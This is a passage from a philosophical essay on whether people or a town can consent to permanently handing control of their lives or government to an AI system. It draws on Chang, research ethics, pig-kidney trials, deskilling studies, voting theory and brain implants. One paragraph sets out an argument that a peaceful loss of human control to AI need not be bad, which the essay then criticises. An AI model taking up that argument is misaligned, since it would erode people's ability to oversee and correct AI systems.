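On most accounts, an event that follows a choice, such as the birth of a child, transforms the person. Chang argues that the choice itself can transform them. Her account applies when two options are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. For someone to whom having a child and remaining childfree seem on a par, flipping a coin to decide seems absurd, and the offer of a part-time nanny may not settle the matter. If the options were exactly equal, a coin flip would be sensible, and adding the nanny would make having a child better.

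At this point, the reasons the world supplies have run out, but Chang thinks the person can create a new one by committing to one of the options, or to a feature of it, such as the bond between parent and child. The two lives were on a par for her before, and she becomes someone who has most reason to have a child. People who choose at random, follow their friends or choose out of fear do not change themselves in this way, although what happens next may well change them.

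In Chang's view, choosing can create reasons, but reasons that do not come from the will take priority, so people cannot justify anything they like by choosing it. If having a child would make someone suicidal, no commitment can make it the right choice. Chang uses this priority to avoid the result in an example she mentions from the philosopher Jerry Cohen, in which a mafioso would acquire a reason to shoot an enemy's kneecaps simply by choosing to.

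It remains puzzling how an act of will could create a reason. A promise gives someone a reason because there is already a norm that people should keep their promises. But Chang's *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* holds that commitments in romantic relationships create reasons themselves, without any such norm. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?* she grants that powers of this kind seem mysterious.

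A more practical problem is that people can mistake ignorance for parity. Like Pettigrew, Chang thinks people can at least put rough bounds on the value of a transformative outcome, but such rough bounds cannot show that two lives are on a par. If someone had no idea how good parenthood would be, the offer of a part-time nanny would not settle her choice, just as it would not if the two lives were on a par. She could then commit to what was really the much worse option, and on Chang's own account her commitment would not make it the right one.

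In Marta's case, reasons may still settle the choice, because a service that lets clients cancel looks better than a contract with no exit. The company would have to show that clients who can leave fare so much worse that the two arrangements are on a par. Marta could then commit to, say, a life free of difficult decisions. She would have to stand behind that life, not just give in because she was frightened or because the other clients had signed.

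A town has no single will to put behind a choice. If 60% of residents vote yes, some may have committed themselves while others went along with their neighbours. Some who voted no may have committed themselves just as firmly to self-government. On Chang's account, these residents could have different reasons, and the account provides no way for one person's commitment to create reasons for another. The council could try to commit on everyone's behalf, but it is about to dissolve itself and would not be there to stand by the commitment.

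The residents acting together over a long period are probably the best candidate to make such a commitment. A town that has kept its library open through every budget cut has arguably committed itself to the library. But that commitment consists largely of the residents' continuing decisions, which they would no longer make after the change. They would also have to show that duties to others, including the children who would lose their say, did not already settle the question.

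### Whether any of this makes consent valid

Valid consent does not require a rational choice, so Marta could fail all three tests and still give the company permission. Passing them would not guarantee valid consent, because sincere curiosity or commitment would not make up for the company hiding records from her.

Authenticity also looks like too strict a condition for validity, since people often agree to things to please someone or to fit in. The company could not check for commitment in any case. Marta's signature would show only that she had agreed, and Chang thinks people can be committed without knowing it, like a man who still thinks of himself as a swinging bachelor but would die to protect his partner of several decades.

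Callard's account is the most helpful on validity, because aspiration could improve Marta's understanding. After two years of handing over decisions and reflecting on the results, she would know things about living with the system that no disclosure could have taught her. A company could reasonably offer permanent contracts only to people who had done this. But the two years would teach her much less if she could not take back control of decisions when she disliked the results, and some clients would use that freedom to leave.

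## The view that consent lasts only while it can be withdrawn

Some people hold that consent to an open-ended arrangement lasts only as long as the person can withdraw it. If Marta could cancel whenever she liked, she would not have to foresee how she will feel after ten years under the system. She could wait, find out, and stop if she hated it. On this view, she cannot validly consent to a contract without an exit, however honestly the company describes it, because nobody can foresee how it will turn out.

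The view is more permissive than it may sound. It would let Marta or a town try the system without having to imagine the result. The company would only have to stop when told to.

### Codes, data and a Canadian court

This view developed gradually in research ethics. In 1947, judges in the trial of Nazi doctors set out ten rules for experiments on human beings, known as *The Nuremberg Code*. Point 9 lets a subject end an experiment only if he has reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible to him. Later codes dropped that condition. The 2024 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to tell people that they may withdraw their consent "at any time without reprisal".

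Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation similarly lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful. But Pistilli and Trevelin point out that once a company has trained an AI model on someone's data, removing the influence of that data means retraining the model, and even then traces may remain. They think it very likely that AI developers are not respecting the right to withdraw.

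Canadian criminal law takes this view furthest. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. J.A.* (2011), a woman had agreed to let her partner choke her until she passed out. He performed sexual acts on her while she was unconscious, and argued that she had consented to them in advance. The trial judge convicted him of sexual assault, an appeal court overturned the conviction, and the Supreme Court restored it, according to *No Consent to Sex When a Woman is Unconscious* by LEAF, a women's legal organisation that intervened in the case. Six of the nine judges held that a person must be conscious and actively consenting throughout. Otherwise, the law would "negate the right of the complainant to change her mind", as quoted in Xtra Magazine's *Supreme Court rules in advance-consent-to-sex case*.

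The three dissenting judges thought the woman had consented while conscious and had not withdrawn her consent. ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases* observes that both sides appealed to her sexual autonomy. Roughly, the majority cared about her power to stop what was happening, and the minority about her power to decide beforehand what would happen. The same two powers conflict in Marta's contract, because she can use the second to sign away the first.

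The majority also had to explain why consent to surgery stays valid under anaesthetic, when the patient can't change her mind either. Wise Law Blog (2011), which is strongly critical of the decision, quotes the answer: Parliament had defined consent to sex differently from consent in other settings, and had given special protection to people who operate for a patient's benefit. This settles the law in Canada, but it doesn't explain why consent to sex and consent to surgery should differ morally. The court was also interpreting a statute about sexual assault, so *R. v. J.A.* is weak evidence that consent must be continuous in every setting.

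### Does research need an unconditional right?

Medical researchers mostly treat the right to withdraw as beyond question, but some philosophers have challenged it. Chwang (2008) argued that participants can sometimes give up the right, or agree to a penalty for using it. In *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw* (2005), Sarah Edwards suggested that competent adults who have consented should not necessarily keep an unconditional right to withdraw.

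In *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010) question whether the right to withdraw can be justified by the idea that consent to research, like consent to sex, has to continue from moment to moment. They describe a furniture maker who agrees to supply 500 beds to a new hotel by 1 June and to pay a penalty if he is late. By May he may be working only because of the penalty. If that made his contract illegitimate, nobody could make a binding agreement about anything. But if the contract is legitimate, the idea of continual consent does not by itself explain why research should be different.

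Their own justification is that researchers know far more about a trial than participants do, and that its burdens are uncertain and vary from person to person. Researchers can also recruit extra participants in case some leave, but a participant has no comparable way to spread her risk. They also argue that society protects the body more than property, and that the public is more willing to trust research if participants can leave.

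Where these reasons are weak, Schaefer and Wertheimer are willing to consider exceptions. Suppose a trial has given people a drug that they could not get elsewhere, and they now only have to fill in a questionnaire one, six and twelve months later. Without the answers, the trial is worthless. Participants could pay a deposit at the start and lose it if they don't reply. Schaefer and Wertheimer think it is an open question whether ethics rules should allow this.

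Almost all of their reasons are stronger in Marta's case. The company knows much more than she does, and the burdens are extremely uncertain. The company can absorb the loss of a few clients, while she has only one life to hand over. The system would also choose her medical treatment. The exception they have in mind is a financial penalty. They note that American courts do not ordinarily force someone who breaks a contract to perform it, so even the furniture maker can stop making beds if he pays. The argument might justify charging Marta a cancellation fee that she could afford, but it does not support a contract she cannot leave at any price.

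The company might offer Marta a discount for giving up the right to cancel, as an airline does with a non-refundable ticket. Schaefer and Wertheimer discuss why some rights should not be for sale. If workers could waive the minimum wage, employers would ask all of them to, and the minimum wage would protect nobody. In the United States, a door-to-door salesman can't offer a lower price to customers who waive their three-day cooling-off period. If the right to leave were optional, companies like Marta's would probably make the waiver a condition of service.

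Another, deeper reason may be that the right to withdraw protects people from domination. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent suggests, someone who freely gave up all protection would still be under another's arbitrary control. The entry compares the right not to be in a trial one can't leave with the right not to be enslaved, which nobody can sign away. It also notes that citizens may delegate many decisions to representatives but may not permanently give up their votes. On this reasoning, Marta's town would be attempting something democracies already forbid individual voters to do.

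The entry also raises a difficulty. If outsiders watched doctors so closely that the doctors could never act arbitrarily, patients would not be dominated, yet most people think doctors would still need patients' consent. So non-domination can't be the whole reason for requiring consent. The non-domination account fits Marta's case well, though, because nobody would be watching the system on her behalf.

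### Lasting effects and continuing power

People validly consent to sterilisation and to donating a kidney, though neither can be reliably undone. If consent lasted only while it could be withdrawn, a donor's consent would seem to expire as soon as the surgeon had finished, and the surgeon would have wronged her, which can't be right.

Defenders of the view can answer that withdrawal is meant to stop what other people are doing under a permission, not to reverse what they have already done. A kidney donor can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect. After the operation she can't demand the kidney back, but the surgeon is no longer doing anything to her that needs her permission. The data regulation makes the same distinction, since withdrawing consent stops future uses of the data but leaves past uses lawful.

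Sterilisation is a single act with lasting effects, whereas Marta's contract would let the company keep doing new things to her, such as selling her flat one year and booking an operation the next. Each of these acts would wrong her without her permission, so the permission has to exist when the company acts. A person can therefore consent to an irreversible change, but not to giving someone else irrevocable power over them.

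This answer allows consent to sterilisation and organ donation to be valid, but concedes that the power to stop does not explain why. A woman who is sterilised at 25 may not know what she will want at 40, and by then she will have nothing to withdraw. If her consent is valid, something else must make it so, perhaps the disclosed ignorance that Villiger relies on. The withdrawal view concerns power over people, so it leaves part of the problem of transformative choice unsolved.

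Military service is a harder counterexample, because a recruit who signs up for four years gives officers continuing power over him and usually can't resign when he likes. Most people think he can validly agree to this. But his term ends, courts can punish officers who abuse him, and the orders must serve a military purpose. Perhaps a person can validly give up the right to withdraw if enough other limits are in place. Marta's contract has no end date or stated purpose, and no outside court oversees it, so she needs the right to withdraw more than a soldier does.

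### Pig kidneys and monitoring for life

Animal-to-human organ transplants are an even harder case because the effects last and others keep power over the patient. Surgeons have begun to give patients kidneys from genetically modified pigs. These organs might carry pig viruses that could infect the patient and then other people, so regulators want doctors to monitor recipients for life, which conflicts with the right to leave research at any time.

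The current trials ask for a lifelong commitment. In EXPAND, United Therapeutics' trial of pig kidney transplants, doctors assess recipients for 24 weeks and then follow them "for the rest of their lives", according to NYU Langone Health's *First Gene-Edited Pig Kidney Transplant Clinical Trial Begins*. They monitor both the kidney and infections from animals. The trial plans to enrol 50 participants and excludes people whose history of ignoring medical instructions might affect their compliance, according to the registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney*. Northwestern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that staff who directly touch the pig kidney must also consent to a surveillance programme for pig pathogens.

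A second trial uses a different pig kidney. According to DecenTrialz's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the GGTA1 KO Thymokidney*, participants must consent to "lifetime follow-up", but if surgeons have to remove the kidney, follow-up ends 52 weeks later. Yet *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates*, a 2026 paper on heart transplants for children, reports that under American guidance, patients may still need monitoring after the organ is removed. Another company, eGenesis, has given pig kidneys to five patients outside a formal trial and expects to start one in early 2027.

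Experts disagree about whether pig-organ recipients who agree to lifelong monitoring should lose the right to refuse it later. Maschke, Gusmano and Gordon (2025), in *Recommendations for First-in-Human Pig Kidney Xenotransplant Clinical Trials*, drew on interviews with 28 transplant candidates, a survey of 142 more, and interviews with transplant and ethics experts. They recommend telling participants plainly that they are agreeing to monitoring, but letting them stop if they insist. If someone who has left develops suspicious symptoms, health authorities can use their ordinary powers. Bobier and colleagues (2024), in *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial*, conclude that if the trials can't go ahead unless people waive the right to withdraw, the trials may not be justifiable. The bioethicist Daniel Hurst says in *Informed Consent Is Central Ethical Issue for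 Studies of Pig Organ Transplants* that it is "anybody's guess" how anyone would enforce such a waiver.

Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, thinks the dilemma does not exist. Anyone with a transplanted organ, human or pig, needs drugs to suppress the immune system and regular check-ups for life. In practice, no recipient gives these up, because doing so would mean losing the organ and dying. A recipient who did would therefore no longer endanger anyone.

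This may be true of heart recipients, but kidney recipients can return to dialysis. In April 2025, surgeons removed a pig kidney from a woman in Alabama after it stopped working properly, and she went back to dialysis. Mass General Brigham describes another recipient who lived without dialysis for 271 days before his pig kidney failed, and who then received a human one. Patients like these survive losing the organ, and they could refuse further tests for pig viruses. Denner's argument also shows only that withdrawing would be disastrous for most recipients, not that they have no right to withdraw. A diabetic's need for insulin doesn't give her doctor the right to inject it without her consent.

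Some authors have proposed a *Ulysses contract*, named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Psychiatric patients sometimes use one to authorise treatment that they expect to refuse during a relapse. Denner rejects the idea for transplants because recipients do not expect a period of impaired judgement. Marta's company might say that she should expect one, since its clients tend to make things worse when they overrule the system. But Ulysses expected his sailors to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, whereas Marta's arrangement would be permanent and the system would decide whether the danger had passed.

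The paper on children's transplants more usefully suggests keeping withdrawal from research separate from duties to public health. Health authorities may isolate a person with a dangerous infection whether or not she has ever signed anything. If they may also test a former transplant recipient against her will, that is because of the danger to others and not because of her old consent, which has ended. The authorities would then have to show that the danger is real, and could not rely instead on a form she signed ten years earlier.

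So the transplant case is compatible with the withdrawal view, though it shows that ending consent does not always end someone's obligations. Marta would have no similar obligation to stay in her contract, because her leaving would not infect anybody. The town is closer to the transplant patients, because people could die if the system ran the ambulances and the company switched it off overnight. That risk is a good reason for making a handover slow and orderly, but not for ruling one out permanently.

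### What it would take to leave

Suppose the company gives in and adds a clause that lets Marta cancel. Even then, she could leave only if she had a legal right to do so, a working means of stopping the system, a usable alternative, enough skill to run her own affairs, and judgement that the system had not shaped. If any of these were missing, she would have ceded control, even though the arrangement was called delegation in the contract.

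The legal right to withdraw is the easiest to provide. It should not carry a penalty too large for her ever to pay, and somebody must be able to enforce it. This is harder for the town, because its council would have dissolved itself. The residents would need an institution that still existed, could end the contract, and could be sued if it refused to act on their wishes. They could not hold a second referendum if nobody had the power to call one.

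To be able to stop in practice, Marta would need her passwords, records she could read, and a bank that took instructions from her again. With personal data in trained models, people can have a formal right to withdraw that nobody can put into effect. Similarly, a patient who wants a brain implant removed needs a surgeon to do it.

Maschke and colleagues want trial sponsors to have an "exit strategy" for patients whose pig kidney fails. Doctors should explain beforehand whether the options would include another transplant, dialysis or care without either. A kidney recipient has more freedom than a heart recipient because dialysis, though unpleasant, is available. Marta's equivalent of dialysis might be a bookkeeper, a niece who could help, and a doctor who still sees patients outside the system. All of these exist today. If most people her age signed similar contracts, some might disappear,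 and her right to cancel would be worth less even if its terms stayed the same.

### Evidence on losing skill

Whether Marta could still manage her own affairs is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to study it in other settings. The best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool highlights possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

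The study compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A few months with the tool appeared to have made skilled doctors noticeably worse at finding adenomas without it.

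The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have missed more. The detection rate with the tool was also oddly low at 25.3%, below the doctors' rate before they had it. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more tired. Deskilling could still be part of the explanation, but the 6-point drop is probably not a clean measure of it.

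Experiments deal better with this problem, although most have studied people learning a skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned high-school classes in Turkey, with nearly a thousand students in total, to practise mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers, helped even more during practice and largely avoided the harm.

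Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two short tasks using a programming library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Developers who asked it to explain things tended to score well, while those who just had it write the code scored badly.

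None of these studies is about anyone like Marta. The students and developers failed to gain a skill, whereas she would lose one she has had for forty years, and old skills may be more durable or may come back quickly with practice. The study of Polish doctors is a closer comparison but has a weaker design. All three studies also cover short periods, and none of the people in them had handed over the final decision. Still, the results agree, and it would be surprising if decades of making no decisions did less damage than a few months of help with some of them. The finding about errors is especially awkward for the withdrawal view, because Marta has to notice that the system has got something wrong to know when to leave.

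The differences within the experiments are more encouraging, because they suggest that the loss depends on how people use a system. Marta could run her own affairs for one month every year, and the company could have the system explain its choices to her instead of just announcing them. The town could keep a small planning office that decided some applications without the system. These measures would cost money and produce some worse decisions, which is presumably why the company doesn't offer them. They would also show fairly early whether people were losing the skill, before their dependence gradually grew too great to reverse.

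Judgement is harder to protect than skill, because nobody can test it in a month. Schaefer and Wertheimer worry about researchers who try to talk participants out of leaving a trial. Giving someone reasons normally respects her autonomy, but when one side has more knowledge and status, persuasion can come close to bullying, and a participant may mistake a suggestion for an order. A system that had chosen Marta's home, doctors and daily routine for ten years would have a far greater advantage over her than any researcher has over a volunteer. If she had come to want what it provided, it would not need to argue with her at all.

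As a precaution, Marta could name an adviser whom the system had no part in choosing, and write down now what would count as a reason to leave, such as losing touch with her friends. If that happened and she no longer minded, the adviser could at least show her what she had written. But she might read it and say that she used to worry too much. The adviser would then have to decide whether to believe her, and would have no authority to withdraw on her behalf, because the right to withdraw is hers.

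## The view that a vote can authorise a change for everyone

Marta can use her own right to withdraw, and perhaps she can give it up, but she has no power over her neighbours' rights. Suppose 600 of the town's 1,001 voters say yes to the company. Those 600 have at most waived their own claims, while the other 401 voters and the children have waived nothing. If the system managed only private affairs, the company could serve the people who had agreed and leave everyone else alone. It can't do that with the police or the budget, because the whole town shares them. So either everybody has to agree, or something other than each person's consent has to make the change permissible.

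### What unanimity costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group a rational person would want to have to agree before the group could act. They set out their answer in the chapter reprinted as Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. A person faces *external costs* when others make decisions that go against her. If any one resident could order road repairs at public expense, for example, each would order too many, because she would get much of the benefit and pay only a fraction of the bill. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero when everyone does. But *decision costs*, the time and effort of reaching agreement, rise. If *k* is the number of people who must agree, C the external costs and D the decision costs, she should want the *k* that makes

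C(*k*) + D(*k*)

as small as possible. The answer depends on what the group is deciding, as these invented numbers show.

| Share who must agree | Decision costs | External costs, ordinary matter | Total | External costs, basic rights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10 | 40 | 50 | 900 | 910 |
| Two thirds | 20 | 25 | 45 | 850 | 870 |
| Nine tenths | 100 | 10 | 110 | 300 | 400 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

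Here the best rule is two thirds for an ordinary matter and nine tenths for a change to basic rights. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people would want near-unanimity before a group could alter their human or property rights, because a bad decision could hurt them so much. A proposal to dissolve the council permanently surely belongs in that category.

Unanimity is so hard to reach because each voter can withhold the agreement that all the others need. The last resident to agree could demand a free house from the company. Her refusal would then reflect what she thought she could get rather than her opinion of the system. If the time and effort of reaching a decision were all that mattered, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule, according to Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*. The company's offer is appealing for the same reason, since a computer can settle a budget without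 a meeting, but the residents also have to consider what the computer might decide.

Rae (1975) objects to unanimity more fundamentally in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, arguing that universal consent is logically unattainable. A government that does nothing is also choosing a policy. If one resident vetoes the system, the other 1,000 must keep a council that they wanted to replace and that most of them never agreed to. Rae remarks that a unanimity rule would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went unfed.

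He also thinks that accepting near-unanimity gives up the ideal altogether. If all but one agree, the one who refused still lives under other people's decision, as she would under majority rule or a dictator. So the town may have good reasons, such as the costs in the table, to require a nine-tenths vote, but it can't claim that such a vote is almost the same as everyone's consent.

### Whether a fair vote is enough

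Defenders of democracy can reply that authority comes from the procedure. People who live together disagree, and on many matters only one decision can stand. If everyone has an equal vote, nobody's opinion counts for more than anyone else's. A resident who ignores the result because she lost is claiming a bigger say than her neighbours. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always lets one changed vote break a tie. On this view, the 600 votes give the council a *mandate*, the authority to carry out a stated course of action. The 401 need not have consented, as long as they had a fair say in the decision.

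The philosopher A. John Simmons thinks a vote is not enough to authorise a change for everyone. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, he distinguishes the power to make people comply from the right to be obeyed, which states claim to have. In *Consent Theory for Libertarians* (2005), he defends the view that this right depends on people's actual consent.

It is doubtful that the 401 consented tacitly by staying in the town. Socrates appeals to tacit consent in Plato's *Crito*, where he refuses to escape his death sentence partly because he had stayed in Athens after seeing how its courts worked. But a person can hardly agree to something by keeping quiet if objecting would ruin her. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* describes Simmons's example of a board meeting at which anyone who wants to object must cut off an arm. A resident who could avoid the system only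 by selling her house and leaving her friends would be less badly off, but she would have a similar complaint. Socrates also knew what he was accepting, whereas the town's residents have only seen how a council works, and nobody has seen how a permanent AI government does.

Simmons's theory also counts against the existing council. He argued in 1976 that few citizens have consented to their state, openly or tacitly, and he is prepared to accept that states have fewer rights than they claim. Anyone who uses his theory to reject the AI system must also say that most residents have no general duty to obey the council. That may be true, but then lack of consent doesn't make the AI system worse than the council.

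Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, explains how people might come under an authority they never accepted. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells Joe to do as she says. It would be wrong of Joe to refuse, and Estlund finds it hard to believe that Joe can escape the duty to obey just by being despicable. He proposes that a wrongful refusal can be void, much as consent given under duress can be. Joe is then under her authority as if he had agreed, which Estlund calls *normative consent*. Her authority covers some of her mistakes too. If she sends Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to look for water, he should usually still go, because she is in charge.

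This helps the company only if it would be wrong for the 401 to refuse. In a flood, it might well be wrong to refuse to follow the system's evacuation plan. But the flight attendant needs Joe for an afternoon, while the system would rule permanently, and nobody can say what living under it would do to the residents. If the company answered that the system would govern much better than the council, Estlund would not think this sufficient, because a task can be valuable without giving anyone a duty to obey whoever is organising it. If one religion were true, a temple to its god might be very valuable, but unbelievers would not therefore have a duty to obey its builders.

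Estlund also limits what a void refusal can do. If you owe a friend several favours and still won't lend her your car, you may be acting wrongly, but she may not take it. More seriously, even if refusing sex were wrong, the other person still could not permissibly go ahead. Estlund does not claim to know exactly where this limit falls, but he notes that normative consent to authority only gives people a duty to obey and does not permit anyone to interfere with their bodies or property. A system that directs the police would need that permission as well. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* denies that normative consent can establish political authority at all.

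### Getting the losers to accept the result

Democracies depend on the losing side accepting the result of a vote, whatever makes the vote binding. Political scientists call this *losers' consent*. The losers accept that the decision was legitimate even though they voted against it. They don't agree to the policy, so this is not consent in the sense of a waiver.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether an AI tool could strengthen it. They recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong priority for domestic workers. Some participants first spoke with an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. Some saw a display that placed other participants along a scale of predicted support, and could listen to recordings of those people describing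 their experiences. Others did both or neither. The researchers fixed every result to go against the participant and chose the profiles in the display to match that result.

Among people who had not done the interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though this estimate was imprecise (90% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). Support for the policies did not measurably change, so people seem to have accepted losing without changing their minds about the policies.

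The interview made people feel more heard, but among those who had done it, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so took defeat worse. If so, this is discouraging for the town, whose residents would be far more invested than paid study participants.

Participants also had nothing at stake, because no law changed. In a follow-up interview, one said that she would have to respect a decision she disliked, but could protest and write letters. The residents who voted no could also write letters, but no official would be able to reverse the decision.

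A more basic problem is that the display raised trust in results that had nothing to do with how anyone had voted. The experiment rigged the results because it needed everyone to lose, but its finding shows that people can come to trust a rigged outcome. Simmons warns against treating people's approval of a state as proof of its authority, because a state could then gain authority by misleading or indoctrinating them. The town would have good reason to use a tool like this to help residents understand each other, but the resulting trust would not be evidence that the vote had the authority to bind them.

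### How far to trust a majority

A vote might also have authority because majorities tend to be right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that supports this idea. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that each of *n* voters picks it with probability *p*, and that one voter's being right makes no difference to the chance that another is. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

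Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), added up over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where *k* is the number of voters who get it right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* voters from *n*. Three voters who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 = 57.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than one voter alone. With 1,001 such voters, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. On average about 551 of them get it right, and chance rarely moves that number by as much as the 50 or so needed to lose the majority.

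If each voter is right only 50% of the time, a majority of 1,001 is no better than a coin toss. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right in fewer than one in a thousand decisions. A large electorate therefore amplifies a slight tendency to be wrong as much as a slight tendency to be right.

Real voters are not independent in the way the theorem requires, even if they vote in secret and never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence makes them tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose all 1,001 residents rely on the company's report about its earlier clients. The report has a 75% chance of being sound, in which case each resident has a 60% chance of voting correctly, and a 25% chance of being misleading, in which case each has a 40% chance. Each resident is still right 55% of the time overall, since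 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. But the majority is right only about 75% of the time, because it almost always follows the report, and adding another million voters would not change that.

The 55% figure is hard to justify for an unforeseeable change. It would normally be estimated from how often people had been right about similar decisions, but no society has made a similar decision. The encyclopedia entry notes that people who usually judge well can do worse than chance on particular kinds of question, and this may be one of those kinds. If most residents wrongly assumed that they would notice any decline in their own judgement, their individual accuracy could easily be 45%.

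Adding voters can cancel out random mistakes, but that doesn't help when no voter knows the relevant fact. Even if every resident tried the system for a month, none of them would know its long-term effects.

The theorem also needs a right answer that does not depend on how the group decides. A jury's verdict can't change whether the defendant committed the crime, but the town's vote could change the standard by which residents judge their decision. Suppose that living under the system would lead them, like Marta, to value comfort over control. If they vote no, they will go on thinking that no was right, and if they vote yes, they will come to think that yes was right. Whichever answer they chose would become the right one, so there would be no independent answer for the majority to get right 99.9% of the time.

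The residents could escape this by agreeing before the vote to judge the options by their present values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for standards that people construct themselves, as long as they do so before deciding. But then even a highly reliable majority would only identify what suits the residents as they are now. The theorem can't show whether their present values should settle the matter for the people they will become, or for people who aren't yet born.

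### Whether consent is the wrong test

Everyone discussed so far assumes that a society needs some kind of authorisation before it changes this much. That can look like an odd demand, because no society consented to industrialisation, yet few people today conclude that industrial society is illegitimate. Industrialisation moved millions of people from farms to factories, altered family life and changed what people wanted, and nobody in 1760 could have understood what was coming. It would never have happened if it had needed everybody's informed agreement.

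Some writers apply the same reasoning to AI to argue that a peaceful loss of human control need not be bad. They compare humanity to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who lost much of their relative power as industry grew. Many of those aristocrats still became richer, and society did not owe them their old position. If AI systems eventually deserve moral consideration, sharing the future with them might be more like making way for one's children than like being conquered. On this view, people should judge the change by whether it is peaceful and whether those affected live well, rather than by whether anyone voted for it.

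This seems right about social change that nobody decides on. Consent matters when somebody proposes to do something to somebody else, and industrialisation was mostly the combined effect of many separate choices. Some of those choices did need consent, however. A landowner who fenced off common land without consent was not excused by the fact that nobody had agreed to the steam engine. The company's offer is likewise a particular act by people who could refrain from it, and the town would be deciding whether to let them go ahead.

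The people who lived through industrialisation also kept some power to change its terms. Over the following century, workers formed unions and won the vote, and governments restricted child labour. Some of the people industry treated worst, or their children, helped to change how it worked. The aristocrats who lost their dominance still had a say in public life. A town that permanently ceded control could no longer make such corrections, even if the handover was peaceful and the first years went well.

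Permanence also undermines the democratic argument that the losers had their fair share. After an ordinary vote, the 401 can try again, and they need to win over only 100 of the 600. The winners also have some reason to treat the losers decently, since they may need their support on another matter. Rae is right that the residents never unanimously agreed to have a council, but its opponents can campaign against it at every election. After a permanent handover, the 401 would have no further chance to win.

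The people left out of the vote would be in an even worse position. A child of six may live under the system for eighty years without ever having had a say. Ordinary laws also bind people who were too young to vote on them or not yet born, but those people can repeal them later. A higher threshold would not solve this, because even if all 1,001 voters said yes, they could not waive the next generation's claims.

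Defenders of the vote might point out that democracies already make irreversible decisions. A town can vote to flood a valley for a reservoir, and the residents' grandchildren will never see the valley. But the grandchildren can still decide who gets the water, what it costs and whether to build another dam. Like a kidney donation, the decision has lasting effects but gives no one continuing power over the people it affects. A vote to cede control permanently would take away later residents' authority to make their own decisions.

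## Brain implants that may change personality

Doctors can switch some brain implants off and ask the patient the same question in both states. This comes close to asking the person as they were before the change. Nobody can do this with a new parent, someone who has taken psilocybin, or the town's residents if they vote yes. Implants are therefore probably the best available test of consent to a change in the person who consents.

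### Stimulating the brain and reading from it

In deep brain stimulation, a neurosurgeon places electrodes, usually two, deep inside the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery below the collarbone. The electrodes deliver electrical pulses, and a clinician can adjust the strength, frequency and length of the pulses, or stop them, by remote control. The treatment is standard for Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement, and it often works very well. Researchers are also testing it for severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In Parkinson's patients the target is often the subthalamic nucleus, a small region that helps to control movement but is also linked to circuits involved in mood.

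A brain-computer interface mostly records brain activity through electrodes, and a computer turns the signals into text, the movement of a robotic arm, or a warning. Even without stimulating the brain, an interface may still change a person through what it lets her know and do. Zhao and Lin (2026) report in *Consent in flux* that in March 2026 China became the first country to approve an invasive interface for routine clinical use, after trials with just over 30 people who had lost the use of their limbs.

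### Mobile and manic, or clear-headed and bedridden

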